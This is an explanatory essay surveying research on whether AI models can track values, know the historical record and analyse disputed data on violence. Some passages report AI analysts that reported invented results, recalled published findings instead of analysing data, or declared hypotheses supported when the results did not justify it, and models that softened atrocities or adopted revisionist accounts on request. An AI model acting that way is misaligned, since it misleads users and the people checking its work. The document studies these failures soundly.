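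ProgressGym has three tasks. In the first, an AI must track the stand-ins' values as the centuries pass. In the second, it must predict their later values. In the third, the AI also influences the stand-ins, which are trained on its answers as well as on those of the next century.

One way to anticipate values is to extend the latest change in a straight line. If an answer scores −1 (rejected) under one century's model and +1 (preferred) under the next century's, the forecast is +3, which the program counts as an especially strong preference. A method that made no forecast and kept adapting to current values scored highest on the prediction task, with 31.7 out of 45. The best straight-line method scored 31.3. The team calls these results exploratory, and the gap is too small to show that forecasting is useless.

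Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", without prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress. It is neutral in the sense that nobody wrote down a list of correct values. But the formula for what they call the "measure of progress", used in the second and third tasks, favours later centuries. If c₁ to c₉ are an AI's similarities to the nine centuries in order, its score at each step is:

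max(c₁, …, c₉) + max(c₂, …, c₉) + … + c₉

The last century appears in every term of the formula, but the first appears in only one. With just three centuries, an AI whose similarities to them were 0.6, 0.8 and 1, in chronological order, would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An AI that most resembled the earliest century, with similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, would score 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. If the team had entered the centuries in reverse order, the same formula would have given higher scores to medieval values.

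This is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to stop an AI from freezing today's values, but it assumes that later values are better on the whole, so ProgressGym can't test whether they are. The team also found that models from centuries further apart were generally less similar on questions about world views. They interpreted this as gradual progress, but a random walk would produce the same pattern.

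The stand-ins are also imperfect evidence of past values. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the team gave it any medieval text, and another AI had translated the older documents into modern English. The collection is almost entirely in English, and the team acknowledges that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king said in part that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject.

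### Later work on lock-in and models of the past

The lead researcher on ProgressGym went on to study lock-in directly. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled one AI that learns from its users' beliefs while the users learn from the AI. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user already believed. If N − 1 users each give the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, the group settles on a false belief whenever:

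(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and other outside corrections, which could prevent the error. In real ChatGPT conversations, the team found sustained drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after some new versions were released, but also some increases. The same loop could occur with a claim such as "humanity is becoming more moral", with each new model learning from people who had heard it from the previous one. The Google DeepMind mathematical study *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also warns of lock-in when an AI's values don't adapt as society changes.

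Other researchers have tried to build models that represent the past better. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on text from no later than 1913, to keep out the modern views that Llama 3 introduced into ProgressGym. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. On the tasks that required a model to write as someone of the period might have, the best score was 71.7, on a scale where genuine passages average 90.

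Underwood and colleagues found that when imitating old writing, even the strongest models exaggerate its differences from present norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. An AI that compared its own imitation of 1850 with the present would therefore tend to find too much moral change. The surviving texts also come disproportionately from elites, so the training data contain little from many of the people who suffered most.

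A historical model can nevertheless change what people believe about the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Britain and the United States how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On average, they rated the past higher, which fits earlier research on an "illusion of moral decline" and shows that people don't always rate their own era above the past. About half then talked to a model trained only on text from before 1930, and the rest to a modern one. Both groups also predicted their model's moral judgements, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her.

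Participants who used the historical model had at first rated the past 0.80 points above the present on a seven-point scale. That gap disappeared afterward, because they lowered their rating of the past and barely changed their rating of the present. Among those who used the modern model, the gap fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.54. This doesn't show that the first group's new opinion was more accurate. A person can disapprove of wives taking jobs and still value honesty and kindness, so some participants may have lowered their rating because people in the past held different values from theirs.

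## How accurately do AI models know the historical record?

To judge progress by any standard, an AI first has to know what the records contain. Models have known school-level history well for some time. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues report in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, scored 95.8 per cent on a standard test of high-school world history. It did much worse when they asked about details that specialists record.

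### Expert questions about 600 societies

In August 2024 Hauser and colleagues tested seven models on about 36,000 facts from Seshat, the databank behind the dispute over moralizing gods. Each question named a society, a period and a feature such as writing, and the model had to classify the feature as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. Historians use the two "inferred" labels when there is little direct evidence but indirect evidence supports a conclusion, so a correct answer had to reflect both the fact and how firmly it is established.

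The correct answer is "present" for 47 per cent of the questions, so a model that always gave that answer would look fairly knowledgeable. To prevent this, the team calculated the accuracy for each of the four answers separately and averaged the results. Guessing scores 25 per cent on this measure, called balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46.0 per cent, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 33.6 per cent.

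The distinction between evidence and inference does not explain most of the errors. When the only possible answers were "present" and "absent", the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In both versions of the test, the best model's score was only a little more than a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.2 per cent on Latin America, 44.4 on Europe, 42.6 on sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0 on Oceania. The team had not expected it to do worse on Europe than on Latin America. The model also did better on the distant past, scoring 55.3 per cent for 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7 for the years after 1500 CE, which most of the dispute over violence is about. It scored 45.5 on warfare, close to its average, but only 42.0 on discrimination and 38.6 on social mobility, which both matter for a moral verdict.

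Seshat's questions about warfare concern military technology and organisation, so these scores don't show how well a model can report death tolls. The test also leaves out everything Seshat codes as unknown, so it wouldn't penalise a model for treating missing evidence as evidence of absence, the mistake that led to the retraction of the paper on moralizing gods.

Peter Turchin, a co-author of the study, says in Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* that models do "very poorly, compared to humans" in some fields, including history. But no historians took the test, and a specialist in ancient Rome might also struggle with questions about Oceania. Developers have since replaced all seven models with much stronger ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a public listing of results, still covers only seven models, so the 46 per cent figure is a poor guide to what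 current models know.

### Historians with and without their books

In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the examination system that selected China's officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and an average of 27 marking criteria for each. The model DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, awarding points for each criterion met and deducting points for errors.

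On questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, all 18 models tested scored below 30 out of 100. Qwen3-235B came first with 28.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, and GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 even with its reasoning mode on. The scores were low mainly because the answers were incomplete. Gemini 3 Pro was rarely penalised for errors, but it met only about a quarter of the criteria for organising facts.

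The models were much better at writing an examination essay in the style of a Qing dynasty candidate than at the other three tasks. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1 on the essay and 17.7 on the others. A reader who judged its knowledge by how authentic the essay sounded would greatly overestimate it.

About twenty history professors and doctoral students took the test for comparison, with and without reference books. The leading models were competitive with them on historical reasoning and essays, but on terms and precise facts they trailed far behind the historians who had books. A model therefore has good reason to look up a death toll or a date. However, looking things up did not help much in this test, because the available collections contained little good material on ancient China. Some retrieved passages were irrelevant and may have distracted the models.

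The most common weakness was bringing conflicting views together, which is necessary to explain the dispute over whether violence has declined. Most models met between 2 and 12 per cent of the criteria for this skill, and the best met 23 per cent. The evidence is thin, since only 97 of the 10,891 criteria test this skill.

The marking may also have favoured DeepSeek-R1, which both marked the test and took it, coming second on the first three tasks. Its marks correlated fairly well with those of historians (0.77, where 1 is perfect), but they could still have favoured answers in its own style. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer their developers' leading models, so the results don't cover the current leading models from those developers.

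### Wars that the news barely covers

A model's knowledge of recent wars depends partly on how much people have written about them. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared English-language news coverage with the number of recorded conflict events in 22 countries between 2020 and early 2026. Myanmar received 0.29 articles per event and Israel 63.9, a 224-fold difference. Ukraine received more than a million articles, but it had so many events that its ratio was only 4.2. The seven countries with the least coverage per event were Myanmar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan, the Central African Republic, Yemen, Somalia and Burkina Faso.

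Nemkova then gave two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from conflict would rise above 130 per cent of their recent level. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries, but deaths rose in only 53 of them. GPT-4o predicted no rises in 120 cases from the four most heavily covered countries and missed all five that occurred, including one in Israel in October 2023. The models seem to have relied on the country's reputation and ignored the date.

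A simple statistical formula that used recent deaths and events, but not the country's identity, did better overall than either model. This comparison is unfair because the models received only a name and a date. More troubling, both models' overall forecasts became worse when Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of the previous three months.

This test used models that are now old and measured their forecasting, not how many past deaths they could recall. But it suggests a risk for any question about trends. A model that treats some countries as permanently violent will tend to miss both improvement and deterioration there. If it also has little information about their wars because few people reported them in English, it may make the present look more peaceful than it is.

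### Atrocities softened or left out

A model can have information about an atrocity and still describe it misleadingly. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, covering 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account based on the distortions of a government or political movement. They asked five models about the events in eleven formats, including a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual or the revisionist account.

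In a second round, the models were prompted to adopt the revisionist version. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judges did not rate as closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
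| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

An answer could fail this test without repeating propaganda. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials either said nothing or spoke of a small industrial accident. When asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident from that year, one model invented a dam burst that had swept away villages.

Under ordinary prompts, the models seldom endorsed a revisionist account outright. Such answers made up 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of each model's failures, and at most about 1.3 per cent of all answers. The models failed mainly by softening or omitting the worst facts, for instance by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". This accounted for 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's failures. Grok-3-mini more often presented the factual and revisionist accounts as equally valid.

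The requested format also mattered. Models did best when asked for a fact-check, a structured record or a textbook passage, and worst when asked for a social media post, a museum label, a speech or debate arguments. Someone who asks for a punchy paragraph on twentieth-century violence is therefore more likely to get a softened account than someone who asks for a fact-check.

The much higher figures in the second round reflect obedience to the prompt more than ignorance of the historical record. A teacher might reasonably want an example of propaganda to show a class. But one type of prompt asked for a post defending a country against "false accusations", and a person who sincerely believed the accusations were false could write the same prompt. The answer would usually have confirmed that belief.

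No professional historians helped to write the accounts or judge the answers. To check the judging models, five people rated 30 of the answers, and the models agreed with the majority rating about 86 per cent of the time. Seven countries supply 84 per cent of the events, and Iran's failure rate, the highest of any country, is based on a single event. All five tested models are small or medium-sized, and developers have released stronger models since, so the best current systems may fail less often.

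Like source bias in the records, softening distorts a trend most when it varies over time. A model that softened its accounts of modern massacres but not medieval ones would exaggerate the long decline in violence. The study includes no events from before 1900, so it can't show whether models do this.

### The same question in another language

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, found that GPT-3.5's estimate of a death toll can depend on the language of the question. They selected 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds from the Uppsala conflict data. They asked the model how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. On average, the estimates were 34 per cent lower (±11 percentage points) in Hebrew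 than in Arabic, and 33 per cent lower (±12 percentage points) in Turkish than in Kurdish.

These averages leave out answers in which the model denied that the strike had happened or described another event. Such answers were much more common in Hebrew and Turkish. In Turkish, the model often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives by Kurdish militants in a cave. If these answers count as zero deaths, the average gap grows to more than 50 per cent.

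Each side's newspaper coverage only partly explains the model's death tolls. The Arabic news reports that Steinert and Kazenwadel checked gave about the same tolls as the Uppsala data, but GPT-3.5's figures were considerably higher in both languages. The researchers suspect that the model confused the strikes with deadlier, more famous attacks or with running totals for a whole campaign. The higher Arabic estimates were therefore not the more accurate ones, and averaging the two languages would not have corrected the error.

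A smaller test of GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern. OpenAI has long since replaced both models. Studies of newer models have examined the related problem of what a model does when documents in two languages disagree.

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, an English Wikipedia article and an article on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English article contained the answer, GPT-5.5 and the other large commercial models usually found it, whichever language the question was in. The researchers then altered the English article so that the two disagreed on a detail such as a name, number or date. All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often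 when asked in that article's language than when asked in English.

The preference remained when the team put the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the other-language article. GPT-5.5 gave the original answer 76.5 per cent of the time in English but only 20.4 per cent of the time in the other language. The facts were more recent than the models' training data, so memory can't easily explain the difference. Two people who asked about the same war in different languages could therefore receive different death tolls, even if their models were given the same pages.

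When a model has to search for its own sources, this preference can't affect the answer if the search returns no pages in the language of the question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Accuracy was 79 per cent in Hindi and between 89 and 91 per cent in the others. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but English sources gave 10 to 12 per cent, and models answered with the English figure.

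When sources disagree, a good answer tells the user so. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models do this by inserting two contradictory statements about invented people, such as the original singer of a nonexistent band, into collections of news articles. With collections of about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers, and with collections of about 1,000 words it never did. The other eleven models also nearly always gave one name or none. The prompt asked for the full name only, which discouraged explanation, but the models still left most conflicts unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction. The researchers ran the reasoning models at the lowest effort setting, so these models might notice more conflicts at a higher one.

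Östling and Kurfalı also swapped the languages of the two statements to see whether the answer followed the language. They report that it did in fewer than one case in ten, but they apparently divided by the wrong total. Four topics, six combinations of names and five languages for the question give 120 comparisons for any two languages, and they divided by 1,200. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 mini's answer followed the language in 97 of the 120 comparisons between English and Russian, favoring the English statement 93 times. Most of the models, including several from Chinese developers, chose statements in Russian less often than those in other languages.

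### Gapminder's test of global facts

Most of these tests concern particular societies, events or news stories. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tries to correct misconceptions about the world, tests models on the kind of broad facts used in arguments about progress. Its *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a test of 365 questions on the United Nations' development goals and other global issues. Each question has a correct answer, a wrong one and a very wrong one. Gapminder puts every question to a model in 108 different wordings, for a total of 39,420 prompts per model.

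Varying the wording of a question shows whether a model's knowledge is stable. When asked what share of the world's waste North America generates, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer, around 14 per cent, in one wording, but chose 42 per cent when told the answer was for a museum poster.

Gapminder displays the results in an interactive chart, but its account of the method gives no scores for models or people. WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a guide from an international school in Beijing, reports that chatbots "far outperformed humans" at the start of 2025, but gives no figures either. The comparison is biased in the models' favor because the test uses questions "that humans are generally wrong about", according to *Artificial Worldview Benchmark*, the code behind the chart.

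The selection of questions could also inflate scores. Gapminder describes the common view of the world as too dramatic and pessimistic, so the correct answers may tend to be the more hopeful ones. If so, a model that always chose the most hopeful answer would score well without knowing the facts.

Three other models grade the answers, and Gapminder calculates the score as follows:

correct rate = correct answers / (total answers − indecisive answers) × 100

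An answer counts as indecisive if it is equivocal, doesn't address the question or is an error message, or if the three graders all disagree. The score excludes indecisive answers, so a model that gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 indecisive ones scores 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. It gets the same score whether it held back on those 20 questions because the evidence was unclear or avoided 20 easy ones. The formula therefore can't reward justified doubt, and a model that answered one question correctly and dodged all the others would score 100 per cent.

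Other scoring rules at least penalise a wrong answer more than no answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals in its general knowledge test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 55 per cent. But the successor scored 33 overall and the older model only 16, because the successor gave fewer wrong answers. This rule still doesn't check whether a refusal was justified. A test on the history of violence, where often nobody knows the answer, would need some questions to which "the evidence can't settle this" is the correct reply.

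### When the question assumes the answer

The questions in these tests are reasonably fair, apart from some of the revisionist prompts, but users' questions often contain a mistake. Before testing how chatbots handle such questions, Suzgun and colleagues measured how well they answered accurate ones. Over two weeks in February 2026, the best of the six systems correctly answered more than 95 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Without the options, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points on average. More than 70 per cent of the errors arose because the chatbot had found no useful source or the wrong one. When it found the right source, it nearly always extracted the right answer.

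The team then altered a detail in questions about real news stories. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article had attributed its figure of 53 per cent to the Center for Progressive Reform. Since 53 per cent was among the options, a model that recognised the number could easily miss the false attribution. The correct response was to say there was not enough information to answer.

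Four chatbots that had answered between 88 and 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly did much worse on 100 questions of this kind.

| Chatbot | False premises noticed (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

Noticing the mistake and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Claude often pointed out the false premise but then chose a wrong option, while Grok sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the problem. Claude's behaviour may be more useful because it tells the reader that the question is flawed. The test was small, used only English and relied on mistakes that another model had written to mislead. Newer models have since replaced the four tested and may be harder to fool.

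The question "Why has violence declined?" also assumes that it has. The evidence supports this assumption for English homicide since 1560, but researchers still dispute it for war in general. A model that just listed stronger governments, trade and nuclear weapons would be explaining several different trends at once, including some that may not exist.

This premise is probably harder to catch than those in the news test, where a single article could show that the question was mistaken. A model that searches for the causes of the decline in violence will find many writers who believe in the decline and explain it well, and their work may not mention that others disagree. A model that does notice the problem could also overcorrect and reply that the decline is a myth, which would mislead the user about homicide.

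Researchers could test for both errors by also asking "Why has violence increased?" and "Has violence declined?" A model that reproduces the record accurately would give the same figures in all three replies.

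## Do AI analysts given the same data reach the same conclusion?

A model with a good dataset doesn't need to recall the history of war, but it still has to make the analytical choices on which human researchers disagree. In a many-analyst study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, so any disagreement must come from the analysis. Researchers have begun to run these studies with AI analysts.

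### When people share a dataset

In the best-known example with human analysts, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, which means their estimates of a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card ranged from 11 per cent lower than a light-skinned player's to almost three times as high.

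One football question might be unusually open to interpretation, so for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) drew a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 new analyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. The analysts unanimously backed the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. If every analysis had had the same 74 per cent chance of backing the original conclusion, five analysts would have done so unanimously for about 22 claims, so some claims were more solid than others. Analysts who rated their own statistical skills highly were no closer to the original results.

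Nearly half of the claims from experiments were supported by every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the claims from observational data. All data on war are observational, meaning that researchers can only record what happened.

### Five thousand AI analyses

Studies of this kind take months or years to organise with human analysts, but AI analysts can do the same work quickly. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with two Claude and two Qwen models. They used the football data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American surveys on television news and political opinions. In each run, an AI analyst received one dataset, one hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. It cleaned the data, chose a method, wrote and ran the code, and reported whether the hypothesis was supported.

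Another model then read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for serious faults, such as estimating the wrong quantity or reporting invented results. In pilot runs, some analysts recalled the published findings of the football study instead of analysing the data. An AI analyst working on war could likewise recall Pinker's or Clauset's conclusions, so anyone checking its work would have to confirm that the numbers came from its code.

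Bertran and colleagues also gave each analyst one of five personas, which differed in what the instructions said about the hypothesis.

| Persona | Runs rejected as invalid (%) |
|---|---|
| Told that the hypothesis is implausible | 21 |
| Neutral | 23 |
| Told that the hypothesis is plausible | 22 |
| Told to look for support within normal practice | 53 |
| Encouraged to search aggressively until something supports it | 57 |

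The valid runs still disagreed, as human teams do. On the television question, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Analysts whose persona encouraged them to search aggressively for support backed the hypothesis more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Rejecting invalid runs narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect, so most of the shift came from telling the analyst to search for support.

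The AI analysts disagreed much less when the researchers gave them the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the football data. Most of their estimates then fell close to that team's. Detailed instructions would probably make AI analyses of war more consistent too, but whoever wrote the instructions would already have made the choices on which Clauset and Spagat differ.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that two AI agents can reach different conclusions even from the same prompt and data, and recommends running an analysis many times. A few runs may not reveal any disagreement. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86 per cent of AI analyses of the football data concluded that referees were biased, compared with 76 per cent of human ones. At the 86 per cent rate, five AI runs would all reach that conclusion about 47 per cent of the time.

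### Analysts with a belief to defend

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI analysts opposing beliefs can be enough to make them reach different conclusions from the same data. They tested four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing belief. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

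Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 to report. On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the beliefs the agents had been assigned. The two groups' reported effects differed in direction for immigration and coffee, and in size for social media and gut bacteria.

Human researchers had already analysed the same immigration data, and the average estimates of those with opposing views on immigration differed by 0.028. The AI agents differed by 0.020, or 72 per cent as much. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare, the agents still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their beliefs.

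The agents' records show that the two sides had almost the same results in the first round but responded to them differently. An agent with an anti-immigration belief took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with the opposite belief saw a nearly identical estimate, suspected that differences between countries were distorting it, and added controls. Either response is defensible, but an analyst who looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will tend to end up with results that support their beliefs. The gap between the two sides grew each round, and grew again when each agent chose which result to report.

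A reader would have had trouble noticing that the agent had chosen among many analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and a majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal reader would, and not the other 99 the agent had tried.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues got a different result using data on the same immigration question. They ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. An anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, most likely because the agents did not have to pick a single result. In the ordinary runs, Claude Code delivered an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, which left less room for selection. The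 study also used newer models. Its results show that belief alone does not always bias an AI analyst, and the risk is probably greater when the analyst tries many methods and reports one.

An explicit instruction to find support had a much larger effect on Claude Code. It declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of runs instead of 10 per cent, but its estimates barely changed, so anyone who checked only the numbers would have missed the problem. Claude Code left out the rule for deciding what counted as support rather than loosening it. An AI report on war could fail in the same way, by following a sound table of results with a conclusion that the table doesn't justify.

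### Do models reason like partisans?

People often reason towards a conclusion they already want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this without being assigned a belief. They took four political experiments originally run with 8,558 people and repeated them with ten mostly small or older models. For example, some of the original participants had learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them more likely to agree with their party. The models received the same cues and answered the same questions.

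No model's opinions closely followed the human pattern. GPT-4o mini and an older Mistral model moderately matched it in an experiment about an energy law, as did a small Qwen model in one about oil drilling and immigration. Models were somewhat more like people when rating the strength of arguments. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, six of the seven models compared moderately matched human ratings, but in another experiment none did. Seven of the ten models also answered too rarely for a fair comparison in at least one experiment.

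A cue that sways a partisan therefore need not sway a model in the same way, but a model can still adopt a belief that its instructions supply. The personas that Miao and colleagues used resemble a user writing "you are a historian who thinks the decline of war is a myth", not a user mentioning a political party in passing.

### Which choices divide the analysts?

Conflicting answers are more useful if we know which choices caused the conflict. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find these choices in the analysts' code. Models identify and group the choices, and people check the groups. The researchers applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the football analyses by Bertran and colleagues, all produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 from the original human teams.

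Balaji and colleagues found 317 forks, or points at which analysts could take different options. That total is rough, because repeated attempts on the same input produced between about 281 and 317. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen were pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and they scored above 1.5 on a measure of how divided the analysts were. To calculate this score, Balaji and colleagues squared the share of analyses that took each option, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. An even split between two options gives 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives about 1.2.

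The analytic choice most strongly associated with the verdict was how analysts calculated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. Two analysts could therefore find the same difference in red cards and still disagree about whether it was statistically significant. However, these associations did not come from an experiment, and the analytic choices together predicted only about 29 per cent of the variation in verdicts.

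From the written reports alone, ForkSCOPE recovered about 64 per cent of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53 per cent of those in the human analysts' code. A user who wanted to know how an AI had measured the decline of war would therefore need its code as well as its explanation.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found cases where a single choice of method greatly affected the result. They gave 150 Claude Code agents detailed trading records from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the American stock market, and asked them to test six hypotheses about market trends. For trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6 per cent. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their answers about volume. Both results can be right because the fund's price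 rose. The choice between total war deaths and deaths relative to population can produce a similar reversal.

Models from the same family tended to make the same choices. Among the agents running Claude Sonnet, 87 per cent used one kind of statistic to measure market efficiency, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents, 34 of which measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who ran only the Codex agents would have seen near-agreement about volume and could easily have mistaken it for strong evidence, when it reflected a shared choice of measure.

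### Does peer review bring agreement?

After the 150 agents had finished, other AI agents reviewed their reports, and the original agents could revise them. Many made substantial changes, and 42 per cent switched to a different measure. But they were no more likely to move towards the middle of the range than away from it, so the spread of answers hardly changed. This is not necessarily a failure of review when a question has several defensible answers, because a reviewer can catch a mistake in the code but can't prove that dollars are a better measure of trading volume than shares.

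Next, the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99 per cent. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. On trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If a good argument had persuaded them, most of the switches should have gone in one direction.

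Showing AI analysts one another's work could make a disputed result look settled. If ten agents discussed whether war has declined and then agreed, the user would need to see their original answers to tell whether they agreed because of the data or because they copied one another.

### Ninety-six analyses of war

None of these studies used data on war, but their methods would suit the dispute. A researcher could list the reasonable options for each choice and run every combination, instead of asking an AI analyst for one answer. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. The options below would give 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 analyses.

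| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Correlates of War (wars between states), Project Mars |
| Minimum size of a large war | 7,061, 26,625 or 100,000 battle deaths |
| Normalisation | none, or deaths divided by world population |
| Break date | 1945, 1950, 1965, 1989 |
| Test | change in how often large wars begin, change in the share of wars that are large |

When the analysis divides deaths by population, each minimum size becomes an equivalent share of the people alive at the time. The work would be cheap, since an agent in the study by Miao and colleagues fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

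Gao and Xiao developed a procedure in which AI agents analyse the same data in many ways, and applied it to ten published studies. One agent lists the possible analytic choices, and another rejects invalid options before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks its code. Gao and Xiao report how many analyses match the direction of the published result and how many are also statistically significant. In one study, all 216 analyses matched the published direction, but 30 per cent were significant. In another, 77 per cent matched and none was significant.

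Suppose the 96 analyses of war produced the following numbers of significant declines, which are invented to show how to read such a result.

| Test | Total deaths | Deaths relative to population |
|---|---|---|
| How often large wars begin | 4 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Share of wars that are large | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

Of the 96 analyses, 42 would show a significant decline. The share would be 21 per cent for total deaths and 67 per cent for deaths relative to population, a difference of 46 percentage points. Changing the test would make a difference of only about 13 points, so the answer would depend mostly on whether the analyst adjusted for population.

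An AI analyst that happened to choose Project Mars, 1950, and deaths relative to population might correctly report a significant decline. A user who saw only that run would not know that 54 other analyses had found no significant decline, or that most of those 54 used total deaths. Repeating the run would not reveal this if the model made the same choices each time.

The four groups of 24 analyses should be kept separate because they measure different things. Large wars could become less frequent without becoming a smaller share of all wars, and total deaths could rise while deaths per person fall. A single score for all 96 analyses would hide these differences. Within each group, the analyses differ only in dataset, minimum war size and break date, so they are closer to alternative ways of measuring the same thing, although the two datasets also define war differently.

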